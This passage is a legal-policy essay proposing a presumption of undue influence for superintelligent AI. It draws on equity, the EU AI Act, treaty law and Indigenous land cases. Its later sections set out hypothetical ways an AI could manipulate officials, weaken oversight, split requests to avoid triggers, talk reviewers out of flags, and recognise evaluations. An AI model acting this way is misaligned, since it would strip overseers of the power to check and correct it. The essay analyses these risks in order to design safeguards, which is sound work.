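The European Union has instead banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, under Article 5 of its AI Act. A regulator must establish that a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and that it materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The impairment must lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

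| | Article 5 ban on manipulative techniques | Presumption of undue influence |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must prove first | A technique, a material distortion of behaviour, and actual or likely significant harm | A relationship of influence and a transaction calling for explanation |
| Who must explain the decision | The regulator must show how the system distorted it | The stronger party must show that the weaker party decided freely |
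| Usual result | A fine or an order against the system | Rescission of the transaction |

In the widower's case, a regulator would need to identify a manipulative technique in two years of friendly conversation and show that he would not have bought the membership without it. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 leave lawful persuasion outside the ban, so the company could argue that the companion had only made an appealing offer. His children's claim would start from his dependence and the size of the payment, and the company would have to explain the payment. However, the presumption helps one claimant at a time, after the event. A regulator can remove a harmful product from the whole market, and can act even if the harm involves no gift or contract.

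The maximum fine under Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the same maximum applies to a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

The Commission gained separate powers over general-purpose AI models in August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the "systemic risks" covered by the rules include "harmful manipulation", and that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office. But *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) identified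 incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of enforcement. There does not yet appear to be a public case about manipulation under Article 5.

The ban does not apply in the UK. Faraoni (2026) adds in *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* that people will sign contracts under AI manipulation even if a regulator has prohibited it, and asks whether those contracts are valid. A fine paid to a public authority would not return the widower's savings, so his family would still need a private claim.

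## Are agreements between states and peoples protected in the same way?

The widower's claim concerns one man's savings, but terms with a superintelligent AI might bind a whole country, including people who had never read them. The law already deals with agreements between groups of very unequal strength, though it protects a weak state much less than equity protects a weak individual. Indigenous peoples who make agreements with governments get more protection than weak states do, but courts were slow to provide it.

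### Five ways out of a treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, is the main agreement on how states make and end treaties. Articles 48 to 52 deal with mistakes, dishonesty and coercion.

| Article | What the state must show | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 48, error | It was mistaken about a fact or situation that was an essential basis of its consent | It may treat its consent as invalid |
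| 49, fraud | Another negotiating state deceived it into agreeing | It may treat its consent as invalid |
| 50, corruption | Another negotiating state corrupted its representative, for example with a bribe | It may treat its consent as invalid |
| 51, coercion of a representative | Someone used acts or threats against its representative to procure its consent | The consent has no legal effect |
| 52, coercion of a state | Someone procured the treaty by the unlawful threat or use of force | The treaty is void |

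Each article requires proof of a particular mistake or kind of misconduct. None allows a tribunal to infer abuse from the relationship and the bargain, as an English court can for an individual. Suppose a small island state depends on a large neighbour for its food, its loans and its economic advisers, and leases the neighbour its fishing grounds for 99 years at a token rent. To escape the lease, the island's government would have to prove a lie, a bribe or a threat, whereas a carer who had made a similar bargain with the person they looked after would have to explain it.

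Article 48 also excludes a state that contributed to its own mistake or had reason to notice it. If the island relied too readily on its neighbour's figures, it may lose for that reason, whereas equity treats such trust as a reason to protect someone. A state that accepts a treaty after learning the facts can no longer rely on error, fraud or corruption, much as Miss Allcard lost her claim by waiting. It can still rely on coercion.

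The island's lawyers cannot simply add undue influence to the list. The text that delegates adopted in committee in 1968 let a state challenge a treaty's validity only through the Convention, according to United Nations conference records (1971). The delegates rejected Singapore's proposal to declare that every treaty is presumed valid, by 31 votes to 21 with 31 abstentions, but a state that alleges a defect must still prove it.

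This strictness has some justification. Nearly every treaty is between parties of unequal power, so inequality alone is weak evidence of abuse. Most governments can also hire lawyers and take their time. The island in the example has neither advantage if its neighbour supplies the advisers.

### Armed force and economic pressure

Before the First World War, even a treaty signed under threat of invasion was binding. *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Rasmussen, 2025) cites the eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, who argued that if the loser could repudiate peace terms, nobody would negotiate and wars would end only in destruction. European powers threatened force to obtain "unequal treaties", which gave them privileges in China and control of more than a hundred ports there.

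States began to reject this rule after they outlawed war in a 1928 pact. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the United States refused to recognise the change, and the League of Nations told its members to do the same. The Munich Agreement of 1938, which made Czechoslovakia cede territory to Germany, showed that an aggressor could use a treaty to gain land without a war.

Some of the legal experts who drafted the Vienna Convention for the United Nations wanted to let only the victim state cancel a coerced treaty, but the group chose to make such treaties void from the start. Rasmussen explains that they did this partly to give states less reason to go to war. Chief Justice Latham gave a similar preventive reason for setting aside Mr Buttress's gift. Making the treaty void also helps a state whose government is still too frightened to complain.

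Representatives of 103 countries debated the text in 1968 and 1969. The Soviet bloc and many poorer countries wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure, but most industrialised democracies opposed this. As a compromise, the delegates limited article 52 to armed force and condemned other pressure separately in the United Nations' *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which is not binding. In it, they deplored the fact that states had sometimes signed treaties under pressure "exerted in various forms".

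A wider rule would have been hard to apply, because states routinely offer or withhold loans, aid and access to their markets to get concessions. But the countries that opposed it were also those best able to exert economic pressure. Opinio Juris' *Unequal Treaties Revisited* (2026) discusses President Trump's October 2025 trade deals with Malaysia and Cambodia in light of the older unequal treaties. Article 52 would not cover those deals even if the two countries signed only because of the threat of tariffs.

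Armed pressure does not invalidate a treaty if the state would have signed it anyway, or if the force was used in self-defence or with the authority of the UN Security Council. Opinio Juris' *Bombs for Bargains* (2026), about a possible agreement between Iran and the United States, points out that states often negotiate amid conflict and severe inequality, which makes it hard to say when pressure becomes coercion.

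A state may also profit from force used by another state. Just Security raised this issue about an agreement giving the United States access to Ukrainian minerals, which Ukraine would sign under pressure from Russia's invasion. An English bank in a comparable position would have to follow the Etridge protocol, but the Convention prescribes no similar steps for a state that benefits from someone else's coercion.

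### Land sold only to the Crown

Britain had tried a different approach in North America two centuries earlier. In the Royal Proclamation of 1763, George III referred to "great Frauds and Abuses" in purchases of Indigenous land and banned private purchases of land reserved for Indigenous peoples. If they wanted to sell, only the Crown could buy, and only at a public assembly of the people concerned. The colony's governor or commander in chief had to hold the assembly, according to the text in Teaching American History's *Royal Proclamation of 1763*.

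Hurley (1985) says in *The Crown's Fiduciary Duty and Indian Title* that the Crown restricted land sales mainly to protect Indigenous owners. The Crown also had its own reasons, since abusive purchases had caused unrest. British officials used the Royal Proclamation of 1763 to help end an Indigenous-led rebellion around the Great Lakes, according to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *250th Anniversary of the Royal Proclamation of 1763*.

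The ban on private purchases protected sellers without requiring them to prove that anyone had cheated them. The public assembly made it harder for a buyer to get a signature from one compliant leader, and it provided witnesses, which Mr Pritler's gift to his neighbour lacked. But the Proclamation also made the Crown the only lawful buyer, so sellers could not get a competing offer, and it put the Crown's own officials in charge of the meeting. Between 1871 and 1921, the Crown used treaties with First Nations to open western and northern Canada to farming, settlement and mining.

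### Guerin v The Queen

Canada's Indian Act kept the main features of this system. A First Nation community (a "band" in the Act) had to surrender reserve land to the Crown before leasing it out, and a majority of its electors had to approve the surrender at a meeting.

In the 1950s the Musqueam, a band of 235 people, had a reserve of about 416 acres in Vancouver. A golf club wanted to lease 162 acres of it. Justice Collier described the negotiations in the Federal Court of Canada's *Guerin v. The Queen* (1981). Frank Anfield, the government official who handled them, discussed the land's appraised value with the club while the band knew nothing about it. He told a man who wanted to build housing on the reserve not to talk to the band's councillors. When the council asked for its own lawyers and appraisers, he said his department would take care of those matters.

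The appraiser, Alfred Howell, thought an annual rent of about 3% of the land's value was acceptable, partly because the club's buildings would belong to the band when the lease ended. Nobody had told him that the club wanted the right to remove them. He later testified that he would have recommended 4% to 6% if he had known. Like the lawyer in *Inche Noriah*, he gave honest advice without knowing a crucial fact. Chief Edward Sparrow asked for 5%, about $44,000 a year, but Anfield called this unreasonable, and the council reluctantly accepted $29,000.

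On 6 October 1957, the band voted 41 to 2 to surrender the land. The Crown signed the lease in January 1958.

| | What the voters had been led to expect | What the lease provided |
|---|---|---|
| Rent reviews | Every 10 years after the first term | Every 15 years |
| Limit on rent increases | None | 15% at the first review |
| The club's buildings | The band would keep them | The club could remove them |
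| Basis for future rents | Nobody told them | The value of uncleared land used for golf |
| Early exit | Nobody told them | The club, but not the Crown, could end the lease every 15 years |

The band did not get a copy of the lease until 1970, and it sued in 1975. Collier found that most of the voters would have refused if they had known the terms. He called the officials' failure to go back to the band "equitable fraud", though he did not think they were dishonest. Many of them, he said, had a well-meaning, paternalistic belief that they knew best. He assessed the band's loss at $10 million and rejected the government's argument about delay, because the band had not known that anything was wrong.

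The Federal Court of Appeal's *The Queen v. Guerin* (1982) reversed his decision. It held that the Crown had only a "political" trust, which courts could not enforce. This was an old view in Canada. Hurley quotes a judge who said in 1887 that the state's obligation to Indigenous peoples was sacred, but "must be free from judicial control".

The Supreme Court of Canada restored the $10 million award on 1 November 1984. All eight judges ruled for the band, but for different reasons. Justice Dickson, writing for four of them, held that the Crown was a fiduciary because the Musqueam had their own legal interest in the land and could deal with outsiders only through the Crown. He thought the Crown's wide discretion made its obligation a fiduciary one, whereas the government had argued that this discretion kept the courts out. Justice Wilson, writing for three, agreed on the fiduciary duty and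 added that the surrender had created a trust. Justice Estey treated the Crown as the band's agent.

*Guerin* therefore gives a people some of the protection that equity gives an individual, since the Crown was liable without any bad intent. But the Musqueam had to prove what the officials had told them and what the officials had left out, rather than relying on a presumption of undue influence. Their proof came partly from the department's own letters and notes, and a band might have lost a similar case if the officials had kept no records.

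### What a vote proves

The Musqueam vote of 41 to 2 was weak evidence that the bargain was fair, because the voters all depended on Anfield for their information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 43 voters had independently had a 60% chance of recognising a bad deal and voting against it. A majority would then have approved a bad deal only about 9% of the time. But none of them could object to a term Anfield had not mentioned, so on that point 43 votes were no better evidence than one. If a superintelligent AI advised a whole electorate, a large majority could be equally weak evidence.

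The 43 voters were also deciding for everyone else in the band, for up to 75 years. An individual who signs a bad contract mostly harms herself, but this lease bound many people who had not yet been born.

The Squamish band did better under a slightly different procedure. In 1955 and 1956, Anfield also handled its surrender of 67 acres. The document was almost the same, except that the band's council had to approve the rent and terms of every lease. The government invited public bids, and the band rejected some of the first proposals before agreeing to a lease for what became the Park Royal shopping centre. The two sites were not identical, and one comparison cannot show that the approval condition caused the better result. But a people that can reject the final terms depends much less on what an official says at the first meeting.

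### Reading unclear terms

Courts in Canada and the United States also interpret ambiguous treaty terms in favour of the Indigenous party. In *Jones v Meehan* (1899), the US Supreme Court held that judges should read a treaty as the Indigenous signatories would naturally have understood it, because the United States had skilled negotiators, employed the interpreters and wrote the treaties in its own language. The Supreme Court of Canada adopted a similar rule in *Nowegijick v The Queen* (1983). According to the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs (UBCIC), the Crown's fiduciary relationship with Indigenous peoples also guides how courts interpret treaties.

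This rule is the closest equivalent in collective agreements to a presumption of undue influence, because the weaker party benefits without proving any abuse. It also gives the drafter a reason to write clearly. But it cannot help with a term that is clear and harsh. The Musqueam surrender document allowed the government to lease the land on whatever terms it thought best for the band, but officials had orally promised something else.

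A government may also be able to override a treaty. Under an 1867 treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche, the United States could not take any more of their reservation unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In *Lone Wolf v Hitchcock* (1903), members of the tribes said officials had used fraud to get signatures and had still collected too few. The US Supreme Court refused to investigate. It held that Congress could override the treaty, and presumed that Congress had acted in "perfect good faith". A court applying the law of undue influence would probably have presumed the opposite.

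### The stronger party's own courts

Canadian courts have since applied *Guerin* to other land. In 1995 the Supreme Court held the Crown liable for failing to keep a First Nation's mineral rights when it sold surrendered reserve land, according to the Centre for First Nations Governance's *Blueberry River Indian Band v. Canada*. The Court also said the Crown's duties must respect a band's authority to make its own decisions. That limit matters because a guardian with a duty to protect people can easily start deciding everything for them, as Anfield did.

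As precedents, these cases suggest that a stronger party should have a duty to disclose every term, let the other side choose its own advisers, and seek approval again if the terms change. They are much less encouraging about whether such a duty can be enforced. The Musqueam waited 27 years for a final judgment and received money for a loss that a second vote might have prevented. The Kiowa and Comanche lost their land. In both countries, the stronger party's own courts decided whether it had any enforceable duty, and the Musqueam could collect their award only because the Canadian government obeys its judges.

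## When should the burden of proof fall on a superintelligent AI?

The Musqueam won their case partly because officials had written down what they were doing. If a superintelligent AI influenced what a whole country wanted, there might be no such record. People could prepare by writing a presumption of undue influence into their terms with the AI. They could then challenge a decision without first proving that the AI had manipulated them.

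Nobody appears to have proposed such a presumption for superintelligent AI. The nearest proposal is in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction* (Hiller and Sewell, 2025), which argues that American courts should presume an AI system malfunctioned if it is advanced, opaque and used to make consequential decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The developer or vendor, who is best placed to explain the decision, could rebut the presumption. But this proposal covers decisions a system makes about people, which a court can often check by comparing how different groups fared, whereas undue influence concerns decisions people make for themselves.

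Other proposals come close. EDRi (2025), a network of European digital rights groups, has a background paper on the EU's planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, that discusses reversing the burden of proof. Faraoni would make contracts that result from AI manipulation "para-void", a category between void and voidable. His rule helps only once someone knows that manipulation produced the contract.

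The term below is therefore original to this reference, and no court or legislature has tried it. It adapts the two-step test from *Etridge*. A decision would be presumed to result from undue influence if a superintelligent AI had influence over the people who made it and the decision calls for explanation. The burden of proof would then fall on whoever relies on the decision, whether the AI or a company that runs it.

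Suppose a country lets a superintelligent AI run its electricity grid for five years, while human engineers can still overrule it. The AI regularly sends the energy minister requests for approval. Most are routine, such as buying transformers, but a few would change what the AI is allowed to do.

### Should the law presume influence?

The minister might have to prove that she depended on the AI. Alternatively, the term could presume that the AI had influence over her and forbid the AI to deny it, as English courts do with solicitors and their clients.

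The gap in knowledge favours the stricter rule. A client who doubts her solicitor can ask another one, but a minister who doubts the AI's account of the grid may find no human able to check it. The AI would also be far more persuasive than a solicitor, and it might not need a long relationship to influence someone. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral judgments. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who used a language model as a thinking partner changed their reported priorities, although the researchers had given the model no persuasive aim.

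Letting the AI dispute its influence would also create a practical problem, because the minister would have to prove facts about her own mind against an advocate better than any human lawyer. The judge might depend on the AI too. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's legislative staff, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots. If reliance on them keeps growing, a court may struggle to find anyone independent enough of the AI to judge whether someone else depends on it.

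Marks gives the best argument on the other side. He thinks a "doctor bot" is not a doctor, and that people may reasonably expect different things from each. He would distinguish systems that companies sell as advisers from systems that users treat as authorities though nobody claimed they were. Someone can also know more than another person without having influence over them; an astronomer, for example, knows far more about the stars than most people do, but could not use that knowledge to get them to give away their houses.

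The comparison with solicitors has another weakness. Courts presume a solicitor's influence partly because clients do not normally make large gifts to their solicitors. But people might normally give a superintelligent AI large responsibilities, because it would do the work better than they could. In that case, the AI might be more like a spouse, whose influence courts do not presume, than a solicitor.

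On balance, the term should irrebuttably presume that any system above a stated level of capability has influence over the people whose consent it needs, if it informs, advises or negotiates with them. This presumption imposes little burden, because nothing happens to a solicitor merely because he has influence over his client. Marks's approach suits today's chatbots, whose users range from indifferent to devoted, but it suits a superintelligent AI less well, because even a minister who distrusts the AI may know nothing about the grid except what it has told her.

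### Which decisions call for explanation?

If the AI always has influence, its influence cannot distinguish a suspicious decision from a routine one (the likelihood ratio is 1). A rule based on influence alone would presume abuse even when the minister made a routine purchase, such as a transformer. Whether to presume abuse must therefore depend entirely on the nature of the decision.

Five kinds of decision are plausible triggers. Each also has a possible innocent explanation.

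| Trigger | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of control | The AI decides which districts lose power in a shortage | It can decide faster than the minister |
| Longer or wider mandate | The AI's term grows from five years to 30, or it takes over the water supply as well | Power stations take many years to plan, and water pumps need electricity |
| Weaker oversight | The engineers can no longer overrule the AI | Their interventions have caused blackouts |
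| Gain to the AI | The AI gets its own data centre | It needs more computing power to forecast demand |
| Decision that cannot be undone | The country scraps its manual controls | They are expensive to maintain |

Weaker oversight is the most important trigger for shifting the burden of proof to the AI, because a minister who gives up the means of checking the AI will find every later abuse harder to detect. She can do this without signing anything, for example by letting an annual audit lapse after the AI persuades her that it is not worth renewing. The rule would need to count a lapse as a decision, or the AI could achieve much of its aim by encouraging people to do nothing.

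A gain to the AI is the closest equivalent of a gift to a carer. The account of manipulation in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly covers an assistant that covertly subverts a user's reasoning in ways likely to favour the AI, its designers or a third party. But people may not know what a superintelligent AI values, so the definition of a gain would have to list things that are useful for almost any goal, such as money, computing power, copies of the system and legal protection.

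*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes several tests of current models that suggest what else to watch for. One asks a model to choose between an AI and an equally competent human, to see whether it favours the AI. Another shows it unlabelled passages by humans and AI systems and asks which it prefers. A third asks for plans under increasing pressure and records how early the model proposes to accumulate resources or power. A strong preference for AI systems would be a reason to treat gains to other AIs as gains to this one. Passing these tests would prove little about a superintelligent AI, because it might recognise them. A gain should therefore be enough to trigger the presumption, but a court should not require one.

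Decisions that cannot be undone also belong on the list, even if they are no more likely to result from manipulation, because a mistake can do much more harm. Wrongly scrapping the manual controls, for example, would be much worse than wrongly repainting them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI manipulated the minister, and a review costs £100,000. If the mistake would cost £1 million to put right, the expected loss is £10,000, so the review is not worth its price. If the mistake is permanent and would cost £1 billion, the expected loss is £10 million, which is 100 times the cost of the review.

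An AI could also avoid the triggers by asking for a little at a time. Twenty-five one-year extensions may not look remarkable, even though a 30-year mandate would. The term should require comparing each request with the original terms and adding up everything the AI has obtained since then.

### What if people's ordinary motives change?

Lord Justice Lindley asked whether a gift could be explained by the "ordinary motives on which ordinary men act". He could answer because most people in England did not live under the rule of the Sisters of the Poor. If the whole country had joined the sisterhood, giving one's fortune to Miss Skinner would have been ordinary, and Miss Allcard's gifts would not have needed explaining. A superintelligent AI could escape the presumption of undue influence in the same way, by slowly changing what a whole population thought normal. For example, giving it control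 of the courts might seem outrageous now, but after thirty years of its influence people might think it obviously right.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) show how small biases could produce such a change. They asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still tended to push the posts in particular directions. Google's Gemma made posts more favourable to every topic tested except atheism.

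Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what happens when people read each other's edited posts. Each person has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and repeatedly updates it:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average edited opinion of the people they follow

Here λ is how stubborn the person is. In the simplest version, the AI edits an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, which pulls it towards ν, the opinion the AI treats as neutral. The closer m is to 1, the lighter the editing. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the population's average opinion eventually shifts by the average bias of a single round of editing, multiplied by

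(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

Suppose opinion starts evenly divided, at an average of 0.5, people are fairly easily swayed (λ = 0.1), and the AI edits lightly (m = 0.95) towards 0.9. One round of editing moves the average post by only 0.02, which few readers would notice. The multiplier is 0.9/0.145, or about 6.2, so average opinion ends up at about 0.62. When the researchers ran a more realistic version on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, the eventual shift was up to 8.9 times the initial bias.

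The models' edits were real, but the changes of opinion were simulated. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) also relied on a simulation, in which 80 AI agents argued against the majority view among 200 simulated people. The agents converted many of these people on capitalism, where consensus was weak. On feminism, where consensus was strong, they mostly moved supporters to a neutral position. If real people behave similarly, this is a serious problem for the trigger, because few people have settled views on how long an AI's mandate should last.

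Experiments on real people have produced different results on how long such changes last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* found that the shift in moral judgments persisted for 14 days, while *Deflecting the Value Compass* found that the shift in priorities had faded by the next task. Even a short-lived shift could matter if the minister signs during the conversation, and someone who talks to an AI every day may never have time to recover. Neither experiment provides much evidence about the effects of several decades of exposure.

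#### Recording a baseline in advance

A country could record its citizens' views before it gave the AI any responsibility. It might ask which powers they would never hand over, how long a mandate should last, and what would change their minds. Any later decision that differed sharply from the record would need an explanation. Courts already use earlier intentions this way when they compare a disputed will with the one it replaced.

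Officials must not update the baseline too readily. Suppose the presumption applies when public opinion has moved at least 10 points from the baseline, and officials take a new baseline every five years. An AI that shifts opinion by 9 points every five years will never trigger the presumption, but will have moved opinion by 36 points after twenty years. With a fixed baseline, the presumption would apply within ten years.

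But a fixed baseline will also pick up innocent changes. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that values differ between generations and that people's priorities change as they age. They also point out that asking about a preference can help create it. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die. A survey about AI written in 2027 would therefore record the effects of its wording along with the public's opinions, and it would omit questions that nobody had thought of yet. Humans should at least conduct it without help from an AI, since the thinking-partner experiment suggests that an AI interviewer could change the answers.

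The greatest danger is that people would treat the record as a veto, which would bind later generations to the opinions of people who have died. The record should only shift the burden of proof. A new generation could still give the AI a longer mandate, but someone would have to explain why they wanted to.

#### Comparing less exposed groups

People could also compare those who rely heavily on the AI with those who rarely use it. Researchers already do this over short periods. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares how often people change their beliefs after talking to an AI with how often they do so after reading static cards. Because researchers assign each participant to one condition or the other, they can attribute a difference to the AI.

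Outside a laboratory, people choose whether to use AI, and those who avoid it may differ from users in age, education or politics. They are also exposed to AI indirectly, because they read posts it has edited and argue with friends who use it. Their opinions would drift in the same direction as users' opinions, so comparing the two groups would understate the AI's influence.

Comparing people with one another cannot show the effect of something they are all equally exposed to. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985), a classic epidemiology paper, gives the example of a population in which everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. A study comparing people with and without lung cancer would conclude that the disease was genetic, because both groups would smoke the same amount. Likewise, researchers who compared AI users with one another would learn who was most easily influenced, but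 not how much the AI had influenced them all.

Rose's remedy was to compare whole populations. But in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, his 2001 commentary on Rose's paper, Marmot notes that researchers traditionally distrust such comparisons, because the people who fall ill in a smoking population may not be the ones who smoke. Countries with and without a superintelligent adviser would also differ in wealth, government and much else. A country might keep one region less exposed to the AI, but its residents would lose the benefits, and they might reject the AI's proposals because they knew less about them. A difference between the groups would show that exposure to the AI changes minds. Because good evidence also changes minds, the difference would be a reason to demand an explanation but would fall well short of proving abuse.

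Neither method solves the problem, and both will probably get weaker as more people rely on the AI. The term should therefore depend as little as possible on what people currently find normal. A rule that any loss of the power to overrule the AI calls for explanation would still apply in thirty years, even if everyone by then thought such a loss natural. The AI could persuade people to repeal the rule, so repealing it should also trigger the presumption.

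### A bright line or a judgment in each case?

Such a rule is a bright line. The alternative is to judge in each case whether the decision as a whole looks suspicious. The UK Supreme Court chose a bright line for banks in *Waller-Edwards*, but a superintelligent AI could exploit either approach.

Suppose the AI makes 100,000 requests for consent and manipulates people into wanting to grant 1,000 of them. Suppose also that a bright-line trigger would flag 90% of the manipulated requests and 5% of the rest. Reviewers would then have 5,850 flagged requests to check, of which 900 (about 15%) would involve manipulation and 4,950 would be false alarms. The trigger would miss the other 100 manipulated requests.

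Case-by-case judgment might do better if nobody interfered with it. Suppose reviewers who consider all the circumstances catch 95% of the manipulated requests and flag only 1% of the others. But they must examine all 100,000 requests and listen to the AI's explanations. The AI might talk them out of flagging half of the manipulated requests they would have caught. It might also redesign half of the manipulated requests that the bright-line trigger would have caught so that they fall just outside it.

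| | Requests flagged | Manipulated requests caught | Manipulated requests missed | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright line | 5,850 | 900 | 100 | 15% |
| Bright line, if the AI avoids it half the time | 5,400 | 450 | 550 | 8% |
| Case by case | 1,940 | 950 | 50 | 49% |
| Case by case, if the AI persuades reviewers half the time | 1,465 | 475 | 525 | 32% |

On these numbers, case-by-case judgment is more accurate in both situations. A bright line is still the better choice for a superintelligent AI, because its failures are easier to find. If the AI splits a large transfer of control into small ones, each is on record, and people can add them up or redraw the line. Reviewers judging case by case would sincerely believe they had made the right decision even when the AI had persuaded them. There is also no reason to think the AI would persuade them only half the time.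 If it succeeded in 95% of cases, they would catch only about 48 manipulated requests.

People should still be able to use other evidence to challenge a request that falls outside the line, just as a claimant in England can prove undue influence without relying on the presumption. This keeps some of the benefit of judgment without making every case depend on it.

The example also shows a problem with calling the rule a presumption of abuse. On the earlier invented figures, a carer who received almost everything a patient owned was more likely than not to have abused their influence, but here 85% of the flagged requests are honest. An unsatisfactory explanation would make abuse more likely than not only if manipulative AIs were more than 5.5 times as likely as honest ones to give one. The trigger therefore resembles the low threshold that puts a bank on inquiry, although it shifts the burden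 as a presumption does. The justification for the rule has to be largely preventive, like the one the judges gave in *Johnson v Buttress*.

### The cost of refusing good advice

The 4,950 false alarms would do harm, because some honest requests would be urgent. If engineers spend a month reviewing a proposal that would have prevented a blackout, hospitals may lose power in the meantime. Suppose each month-long delay to an honest request costs £1 million on average, and the reviews always reach the right answer. The delays would cost £4.95 billion, so the trigger would be worthwhile only if stopping the 900 manipulated requests saved more than £5.5 million per request on average.

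That average could be misleading, because most manipulated requests might do little harm while a single one that permanently ended human control of the grid could do more harm than all the delays combined. A country cannot estimate that loss well, so it has reason to be strict about irreversible transfers of control and much more relaxed about everything else.

Lord Bingham accepted in *Etridge* that no set of rules could prevent every mistake. He wanted minimum requirements that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level and be "clear, simple and practically operable". For the grid, this might mean letting the AI take urgent, reversible measures, such as rerouting power, and reviewing them afterwards. The AI would have to justify scrapping the manual controls before doing so. People would still need to watch it, because an AI that ran the grid could create or exaggerate emergencies.

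Too many reviews could also make each one worse. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 85 cases out of 100 may start approving cases without reading them.

Too much protection also restricts the people it is supposed to help. Lord Nicholls thought that couples must be free to borrow against their homes, because the homes were theirs. A country may have good reasons to let an AI run its grid for 30 years, and a rule that made this practically impossible would replace the country's judgment with that of whoever wrote the rule. The rule's writers might believe they were protecting the country, as Frank Anfield believed he was protecting the Musqueam.

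### Is the presumption unfair to an honest AI?

An honest AI could fairly complain that this burden of proof treats it like a manipulator. It would have to justify thousands of good proposals, and might have some rejected because it could not prove that nobody had been improperly influenced. Past good behaviour would not exempt it from the strictest triggers, because a manipulative AI waiting for a large enough opportunity would have the same record.

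English law already treats people similarly. Nourse held in *Hammond* that a court can set aside a gift even when the recipient's conduct was unimpeachable. But setting aside a gift to a blameless neighbour may still damage her reputation because, as Lord Nicholls cautioned in the House of Lords, "undue influence" has a connotation of impropriety. When applied to an AI, the term could avoid this if it meant only that a decision needs an explanation, without implying that the AI did anything wrong.

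How unfair the burden is also depends on who bears it. A company that relies on the decision has chosen to profit from a system whose influence nobody can measure, and it can reasonably be asked to explain the decision. If the AI itself bears the burden, the unfairness matters only if an AI can be wronged, which philosophers dispute.

Human safety is also a reason to treat the AI fairly, whatever its moral status. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect AI systems with their own goals to come into strategic conflict with humans, possibly violently. They argue that giving such systems legal rights, including the right to make contracts, would make humans safer because both sides could then gain more from cooperating than from fighting. But an AI has little reason to bargain if humans can escape any bargain they later regret. A presumption that even an honest AI could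 not rebut would let humans do this, much as the Iowa rule in *Jackson v Schrader* effectively banned gifts to a trusted daughter.

The triggers reduce this problem because they don't apply to most bargains. An AI that asked for short, narrow mandates, left human oversight in place and made its changes easy to reverse would rarely have to explain anything. Those limits would keep a manipulative AI from getting much of what it wanted, though they would also make an honest AI somewhat less efficient.

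## Could a superintelligent AI meet that burden, and what if it did not?

Suppose the AI that runs the grid asks for its five-year mandate to be extended to 30 years, and the minister agrees. The presumption applies, so the AI or the company behind it must show that she decided freely. In an English court, that would mean proving she acted after "full, free and informed thought", a phrase that *Jennings v Cairns* (2003) took from earlier cases.

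*Hart v Burbidge* (2013) shows how someone can fail to meet that burden without being dishonest. *Influencing factors* (Foskett, 2014) describes how Phyllis Hart, an 86-year-old widow, gave about £700,000, nearly everything she had, to her daughter Susan and Susan's husband within eight months. They used it to buy a farmhouse where all of them would live, but Mrs Hart got no share in it. Her solicitor, who did not know that she had already handed over £290,000, had advised her to take a share, but nobody followed his advice. The judge found no deliberate wrongdoing, but Susan could not show that her mother had acted independently.

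### Evidence that could change the odds

Evidence helps the AI only if it is more likely when the minister decided freely than when the AI manipulated her. In the example of the patient and the carer, such evidence cut the odds of abuse from 12:9 to 3:9. But if an abusive carer could have produced the same evidence as easily as an honest one, the odds stay at 12:9, a 57% probability of abuse.

Human liars often give themselves away by forgetting details or contradicting their bank statements. A superintelligent AI would make few such mistakes. If an honest AI gave a convincing explanation 99% of the time and a manipulative one did so 98% of the time, a convincing explanation would lower the odds of manipulation only from 12:9 to about 11.9:9.

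The AI might also meet the burden too easily. In the invented grid example, 85% of flagged requests were honest. If the AI only had to show that free consent was more likely than not, it could cite that figure without offering any evidence about the minister. The term should therefore require evidence about the particular decision, and a higher standard of proof where a mistake would be permanent. To reduce a 15% chance of manipulation to 1%, the AI would need evidence about 18 times as likely if the minister had decided freely as if the minister had been manipulated.

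### The AI's account and its records

The AI's own account can damage its case more than it can help. Engineers would learn something important if they checked its claims and found a false one, but much less if every claim was true, because the AI could have misled the minister by choosing which truths to tell her. For example, it might correctly explain that power stations take 12 years to plan without mentioning that the country could renew a five-year mandate.

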